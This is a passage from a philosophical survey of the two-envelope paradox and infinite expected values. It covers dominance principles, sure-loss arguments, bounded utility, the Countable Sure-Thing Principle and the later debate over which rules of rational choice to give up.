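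She could reach the same verdict from the fact that A and B both have infinite expected value, but then she would also have to be indifferent between a St Petersburg prize and that same prize plus 1. Dietrich and List avoided this by keeping state-wise dominance, the principle that an option which pays more in every fully specified state of the world is better. Together with the indifference principle, it implies that adding 1 to envelope B in Chalmers's game makes B better than A, because B with the bonus is better than B without it, and B without it is as good as A.

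Dietrich and List, like Chalmers, rejected event-wise dominance. Finding 2 in A is an event that contains two states, one with 1 in B and one with 4. The player prefers B given this event, but she would prefer A if she knew that B held 1. Dietrich and List argued that dominance reasoning is appealing because of cases where one option is better in every state, and that event-wise dominance draws on this appeal without justification. Russell and Isaacs's *Infinite Prospects* (2020) instead defends event-wise reasoning and treats a form of state-wise dominance as a special case of it.

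Dietrich and List also described a conflict of the same kind that involves no expected values. Let both amounts be fractions strictly between 0 and 1, with the same distribution, and let every pair of such fractions be possible. A player who follows maximax, which ranks options by their best possible outcome, always switches after looking in A, because B might contain something closer to 1. A player who follows maximin, which ranks options by their worst possible outcome, always keeps A, because B might contain something closer to 0. Yet before looking, both players should be indifferent. (There is no largest or smallest such fraction, so "best" and "worst" here have to mean the limits of 1 and 0.)

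So a player can have the same preference for every amount they might find, yet have no preference while the envelope is sealed, even if all the amounts are below 1. The example needs infinitely many possible amounts, since a maximax player who found the largest possible amount would have no reason to switch. It is weaker evidence that event-wise dominance fails for rational people, because both rules ignore how probable the outcomes are, and a defender of event-wise dominance could count the conflict as one more reason to reject those rules. Someone who maximises expected value would not face this conflict with these envelopes, because the expected gain from switching is defined and equals zero.

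### A test for the indifference principle

Dietrich and List called the indifference principle "uncontestable", but Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane challenged it in *Preference for equivalent random variables* (2009) with a theorem that Meacham presents in a simplified form. The following example is Meacham's, with the amounts doubled to match the St Petersburg game used here.

Let S be the prize from a St Petersburg game, and toss another fair coin. Gamble X pays 2 if that coin lands heads and 2S if it lands tails. Gamble Y pays 2S on heads and 2 on tails. Like S, X and Y each pay 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. By the indifference principle, S, X and Y are all equally good. Yet however the coin lands, one of X and Y pays 2 and the other pays 2S, so X + Y is always 2 more than 2S.

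This is odd, but it isn't yet a contradiction. To get one, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane assumed that anyone who is indifferent between two gambles is also indifferent between nothing and their difference, that is, receiving the payoff of one and paying out the payoff of the other. They also assumed that indifference is transitive. The argument then goes:

1. X and S are equally good, so X − S is as good as nothing.
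2. S and Y are equally good, so S − Y is as good as nothing.
3. By transitivity, X − S and S − Y are equally good.
4. So their difference, (X − S) − (S − Y), is as good as nothing.

But that difference is X + Y − 2S, which is 2 in every state, and 2 for certain is better than nothing.

The assumption about differences is stronger than anything Dietrich and List claimed. Their principle implies that A and B are equally good in the envelope game, and that B − A and A − B are equally good, because the two quantities in each pair have the same distribution. It doesn't imply that either difference is as good as nothing. Clark and Shackel had suggested that the puzzle hardly changes if the player gets nothing for keeping A and receives or pays the difference if she switches. But this changes a great deal for the indifference principle, because switching is now a gamble with infinite weighted gains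 and losses, while keeping A gives her a certain zero.

Meacham keeps the indifference principle but denies that indifference is transitive if it just means having no preference either way. X − S pays 2 − S on heads and S on tails. A player may have no preference between this gamble and nothing, and still have none if someone adds 1 to the gamble, though adding 1 clearly improves it. If indifference instead means that two options have the same value, it is transitive, but then X − S and nothing differ in value, even though X and S don't. The argument fails on either reading. In 2003 Meacham and Weisberg had held that decision theory leaves the sealed envelopes unranked. Meacham's later theory orders the outcomes of each gamble from lowest to highest before comparing them, and on that comparison A and B are exactly equal.

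Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane instead gave up the indifference principle, which has an unwelcome consequence that no argument about differences can remove. A gamble that pays the average of X and Y always pays S + 1, so by state-wise dominance it is better than S, and therefore better than both X and Y. Meacham accepts results of this kind and concludes that an average must lie between the things averaged only when there are finitely many states. A player who holds X would then pay to exchange half of it for half of Y, although she considers X and Y equally good and the payoffs are already measured in utility.

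## Sure losses and the case against the preferences, 2004 to 2025

If the argument for switching is bad, it should be possible to make money from someone who follows it. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne showed how in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003). Their puzzle "Two tickets to paradise" appeared in *Mind* in 2004. In it, lottery ticket A pays 1 with probability 1/8, 2 with probability 7/32, 4 with probability 21/128, and so on. The prizes keep doubling, while each probability after the second is three quarters of the one before, so the expected value is infinite.

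Before the draw, the lottery officials offer the buyer ticket B in exchange for A and one cent. Once they know what A pays, they will roll a seven-sided die to set what B pays. If A pays 1, B will pay 2 whatever the roll. If A pays more, B will pay double that amount on three of the faces and half on the other four, for an average of 3/7 × 2 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 8/7 of what A pays. The expected gain always exceeds the fee, so the buyer accepts. The officials then offer a third ticket for B and another cent, with the same odds of doubling or halving what B pays. He accepts again, and they hand him back ticket A, leaving him two cents poorer. They haven't lied about the odds, because the pairs are symmetrical. For example, (4, 8) is exactly as probable as (8, 4).

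Chalmers's diagnosis blocks both trades, since the buyer agrees to them before he knows any amount. Arntzenius and his co-authors therefore added a game in which the player learns one ticket's amount before each trade. Officials hold the draw in secret. They tell the player what A pays and offer to add B − A to her bank account for one cent. They then erase her memory of that amount, tell her what B pays, and offer to add A − B for another cent. Suppose the tickets pay 4 and 8. She expects to gain 4/7 when she sees 4 and 8/7 when she sees 8, so she accepts both offers. The two transfers cancel and she loses two cents, even though each time she knew one ticket's amount and her expected gain was finite.

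Another version needs no memory loss. Two friends who have agreed to share their winnings sit in separate rooms. One learns what A pays and the other learns what B pays. Each has reason to pay, and if both do, they lose two cents between them.

### Whether the loss is the player's fault

Arntzenius and colleagues found no mistake in either round. In their view, the player loses money because she cannot irrevocably commit her later self to a plan, which they call an "inability to self bind". If she could, she should commit to refusing both offers, but someone without this ability can be perfectly rational and still lose.

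They defended this with a case that involves no chance. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from Eden. Whichever other pieces she takes, she is better off taking the one on offer, so she takes them all. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives the pieces values of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion a value of −10. Eve ends up at −9, although she could have had 0 by refusing every piece. The whole apple is worth only 1, so she would end up worse off even if there were a limit on how good outcomes could be.

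Meacham objected that a game with binding is a different game, and that a theory that leads people to disaster in one situation can't be defended by saying they would have been fine in another. Some rules avoid the disaster without binding; if none could, the defence would work. Under Meacham's "cohesive decision theory", an agent should follow whichever plan looks best by her initial beliefs and values, so in effect she does what she would have bound herself to do. The plan can include an action for each thing she might learn, so she doesn't have to ignore new information.

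In the ticket game, though, refusing both offers is not the best plan. Suppose the player resolves to pay whenever the amount she sees is at most 1,024. If both tickets pay that much or less, she loses two cents. If one pays 1,024 and the other 2,048, which has a probability of about 1.4 per cent, she pays only once and gains 1,024. Her expected gain is about 14.4. Raising the limit increases the expected gain without bound, so no plan is best. Meacham allows an agent in this position to settle for any option with a sufficiently high expected value. A player who did so would still usually lose two cents, but in exchange for a chance of a much larger gain.

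### Lin's trip to Long Beach

Russell and Isaacs blame the player's preferences. Their character Lin values money linearly, meaning each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last, and she owns a ticket, A, for a St Petersburg game. Someone in Long Beach offers her $100 plus B, a ticket for a separate game, in exchange for A. The trip costs $50, but B plus the remaining $50 seems clearly better than A, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid $16. She values A more than any finite amount, including the $116 she would now get by swapping, so she keeps A and goes home $50 poorer.

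The same would have happened whatever B had paid. Lin has followed a dominated plan, since staying at home would have left her better off in every possible case.

If Lin foresees her change of mind, she will stay at home, but in a second story she loses money even with foresight. The other owner will visit her unless she pays $50 to prevent it. If they meet, he will tell her what A has paid and then offer her B in exchange for A and $100. She knows that she will accept, whatever A has paid. Before she learns what A has paid, though, she would rather lose $50 than give up A and $100 for B, so she pays to keep him away. She could have saved the $50 by letting him come and refusing the trade.

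In these stories, what Lin prefers now conflicts with what she would prefer given further facts. The Countable Sure-Thing Principle forbids such conflicts. It applies when the possibilities are divided into finitely or infinitely many exclusive events, each with a positive probability. If B is at least as good as A given every event, the principle requires B to be at least as good overall. If B is also strictly better given at least one event, B must be strictly better overall.

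Lin prefers B given each amount that A might pay, and A given each amount that B might pay, so the principle implies that she should prefer each ticket to the other. Chalmers took the same conflict to refute event-wise dominance, but Russell and Isaacs suspect that it counts against the preferences instead.

Their reason is that decision theorists already accept the same principle for finitely many events. It is the Sure-Thing Principle of the statistician Leonard Savage, a central axiom of expected utility theory, and people who violate it get into the same kinds of trouble as Lin:

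- They can end up following dominated plans.
- They sometimes pay to avoid information. Someone who satisfies the standard axioms never expects free information to make her choices worse, as long as she can tell exactly what she has learned.
- They reject expert advice. Suppose a friend with Lin's beliefs and values finds out what B has paid, and may tell her only what to do. He will tell her to keep A. Beforehand, Lin would rather commit herself to trading than follow him.

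Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone who thinks these faults are serious when a question has two possible answers should also think so when it has infinitely many. Even when looking out of a window, nobody has a finite list of everything they might see.

This is also Russell and Isaacs's reply to Arntzenius and colleagues. Eve had no best plan, because for any finite number of pieces she could have taken one more. Lin, by contrast, should have followed the plan of staying at home, which is not dominated. The idea that an earlier and a later self are like two players who each act rationally and jointly lose would equally excuse violations of Savage's finite principle. Russell and Isaacs admit that some philosophers accept that result, and they address their argument to those who don't.

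They also assume that Lin can rank any two options. Meacham and Weisberg had denied in 2003 that decision theory ranks the sealed envelopes, and someone who extended this denial to B plus $50 could say that Lin has no reason to set out. She would then avoid paying the cab fare, but she would still violate the principle, because it requires her to prefer B overall as long as she prefers B given each amount in A.

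### What the remedy rules out

The obvious remedy is to put an upper limit on utility. Suppose the envelopes contain money, and x dollars have a utility of 1 − 1/x, which never reaches 1. The prizes 2, 4, 8 and so on then have utilities of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. The expected utility of an unopened envelope is

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 3/4 + 1/8 × 7/8 + … = 2/3

which is also the utility of 3 dollars. So a player who finds 2 should switch, and one who finds 4 or more should keep it. The expected gain at 2 is 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12, the losses at all the larger amounts add up to 1/12 as well, and before looking she can be indifferent.

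Even if each extra dollar is less useful than the last, the paradox can return with larger prizes. Let utility be the logarithm of the amount to base 2, which grows slowly but has no limit. The original prizes then have utilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the game has an expected utility of 2, the same as 4 dollars for certain. But if the prizes are changed to 2^(2^n), which gives 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, their utilities are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the same numbers as the dollar prizes in the original game. Muller and Marwala (2019), in *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox*, credit the general point to Karl Menger, who made it in 1934.

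Russell and Isaacs think that bounded utility is sufficient but more than the principle requires. Their condition, Limitedness, rules out any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. They define "twice as good" relative to a baseline, such as staying at home. An aquarium visit is at least twice as good as a park visit if a coin toss between the aquarium and staying at home is at least as good as the park for certain. Bounded utility satisfies Limitedness because repeated doubling eventually exceeds any bound. If the first prospect is 1 unit better than the baseline and nothing is more than 1,000 units better, the tenth doubling is impossible.

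But Limitedness allows some things to be infinitely better than others. Suppose Maggie would take any chance of the aquarium over a guaranteed trip to the park. She compares options first by their chance of the aquarium, and considers the chance of the park only to break ties. No ordinary utility function can represent these preferences, but she can't keep doubling with only these three outcomes, because no probability exceeds 1. Limitedness excludes an infinite sequence of outcomes, each infinitely better than the last.

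Russell and Isaacs prove that, for complete and transitive preferences over gambles with given probabilities, Limitedness and the standard axiom for finite mixtures of gambles are together equivalent to their countable principle. One odd consequence is that someone may give today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on for ever, but may not do the reverse. Russell and Isaacs say they have no hope of motivating this structure by intuition.

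Without Limitedness, Lin cannot even name a fair price for her ticket. The ticket is worth more than any finite sum because, for every n, it is better than a version of the game that stops after n tosses, which is worth n. But it is worth less than anything better than every finite sum, because it is certain to pay a finite amount. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) nevertheless gives the game a value in the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite ones, and gives a 50% chance of playing the game exactly half that value. This distinguishes gambles that would otherwise all have the same infinite value. It doesn't help Lin on the doorstep, because her ticket's value still exceeds every amount that B could have paid.

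### Snickers bars and long lives

Russell and Isaacs don't rely on the feeling that nobody should pay much for a St Petersburg ticket, since people judge large numbers badly. In one experiment, people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. Russell and Isaacs also take seriously two arguments that sensible preferences can be unbounded.

Vann McGee argued in 1999 that bounded utility forces a person to care less and less about the distant future. At some point she must prefer a Snickers bar today to a thousand years of utter happiness starting then. Suppose, for example, that her total utility cannot exceed a million times the value of the bar. If the value of each thousand-year period adds to the total, at most a million periods can be worth more than the bar. After those, she should take the chocolate. (The argument assumes that the bar adds the same utility whatever else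 happens to her.)

The second example comes from Arntzenius and colleagues. For any chance above zero, however small, Methuselah would prefer that chance of some sufficiently long extension of his life to a certain dollar. At a chance of one in a million, the extension must be worth more than a million times as much as the dollar, and at smaller chances more still, so his utility has no limit. His preferences seem coherent, and Russell and Isaacs agree that they "seem fine". (A Maggie-like ranking, with some finite lifespan infinitely better than a dollar, would also fit them, but that is hardly what Methuselah has in mind.)

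But someone can now build a St Petersburg game whose prizes are years of life. Methuselah would give up any finite lifespan to play it, although the game is certain to give him a finite lifespan. He will follow dominated plans, just as Lin did. Russell and Isaacs are even more troubled by versions about saving large numbers of people from harm, and write, "To be honest, we're not sure what to think."

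Later work has not settled the matter. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, examined a generalisation of Methuselah's attitude, the view that for any finite good and any chance above zero, there is a larger finite good such that it is better to have that chance of getting it than to have the smaller good for certain. General principles about how new information should affect choices count against this view, but restricted versions of those principles support it when combined with stronger background assumptions. Russell does not know whether the view is true, and finds all the consistent positions very strange.

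Goodsell (2023), in the dissertation *Unbounded Utility*, took the other side. Goodsell proves that the Countable Sure-Thing Principle is inconsistent with unbounded utility, so the two sides agree about the conflict. But Goodsell thinks that limiting utility creates problems serious enough to make the complications of unbounded utility seem more acceptable, and develops a provably consistent theory that keeps much of the orthodox framework. Goodsell lists Russell and Isaacs among those who set a finite limit on utility, which is slightly unfair, since they allow infinite values.

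### Which rules to give up

Ackermans argues in the same direction as Chalmers and uses the puzzle to test rules of choice. Under one of these rules, Expectation Dominance, an agent should accept an offer if its expected gain is positive given every event in a finite or countably infinite division of the possibilities. The last step of the argument for switching, which Chalmers rejected, relies on this rule. Besides the sealed envelopes, Ackermans cites a case against a similar rule from Lee's *The Two-envelope Paradox: Asymmetrical Cases* (2013).

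Lee considered the coin-toss version that Nalebuff had told, in which the envelopes are not alike. Most people think that envelope B is better in this version. Lee argued that all the arguments for this belief fail, and that B is not preferable if the expected values are infinite.

An example shows what goes wrong with the event-wise argument. Let A contain 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 3/16, 4 with probability 9/64 and so on, with each probability three quarters of the one before. Given any amount x in A, the average for B is 1.25x. But given 2 in B, A contains 1 or 4 with odds of 16 to 9, so the average for A is 2.08, which is 4 per cent more than the amount in B. The same is true for every larger amount in B. If B contains 1/2 or 1, A must contain double. So here too, Expectation Dominance favours each envelope over the other.

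It is harder to accept that B is no better. In this example, B is 25/24 times as likely as A to contain 2, and the same is true of 4 and every larger amount. Its only disadvantage is a 1/8 chance of containing 1/2, which A never contains. Someone who judges gambles only by their prizes and probabilities, as Dietrich and List recommended, still has a good reason to want B.

Ackermans's second target is a rule that Arntzenius and colleagues named Preference Reflection. It requires the value a person gives an option now to match the value she expects, on average, to give it later. In Clark and Shackel's game, a player who is about to open A expects to value switching at 7/12 on average. The rule would therefore set the expected gain at 7/12 now, but that gain is undefined. Ackermans concludes that one must give up either the rule or the probability distributions that lead to the conflict. The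 distributions are hard to give up in Chalmers's game, because a fair coin fixes the probabilities. Anyone who wants to keep the rule there has to object to the utilities instead, as Russell and Isaacs do.

The last rule is Alan Hájek's Avoid Certain Frustration. A person should not choose an option if she is certain that a rational future self will wish she had chosen the other one, unless this is true of both options. Ackermans applies the rule to a player who will see what A contains and then be sure to wish she had B, and counts the result against the rule, which other philosophers had already widely rejected. But if the player will open only the envelope she chooses, she is certain to be disappointed either way, so the exception applies and the rule doesn't require her to switch. It favours B only if she will see the contents of A whichever envelope she takes.
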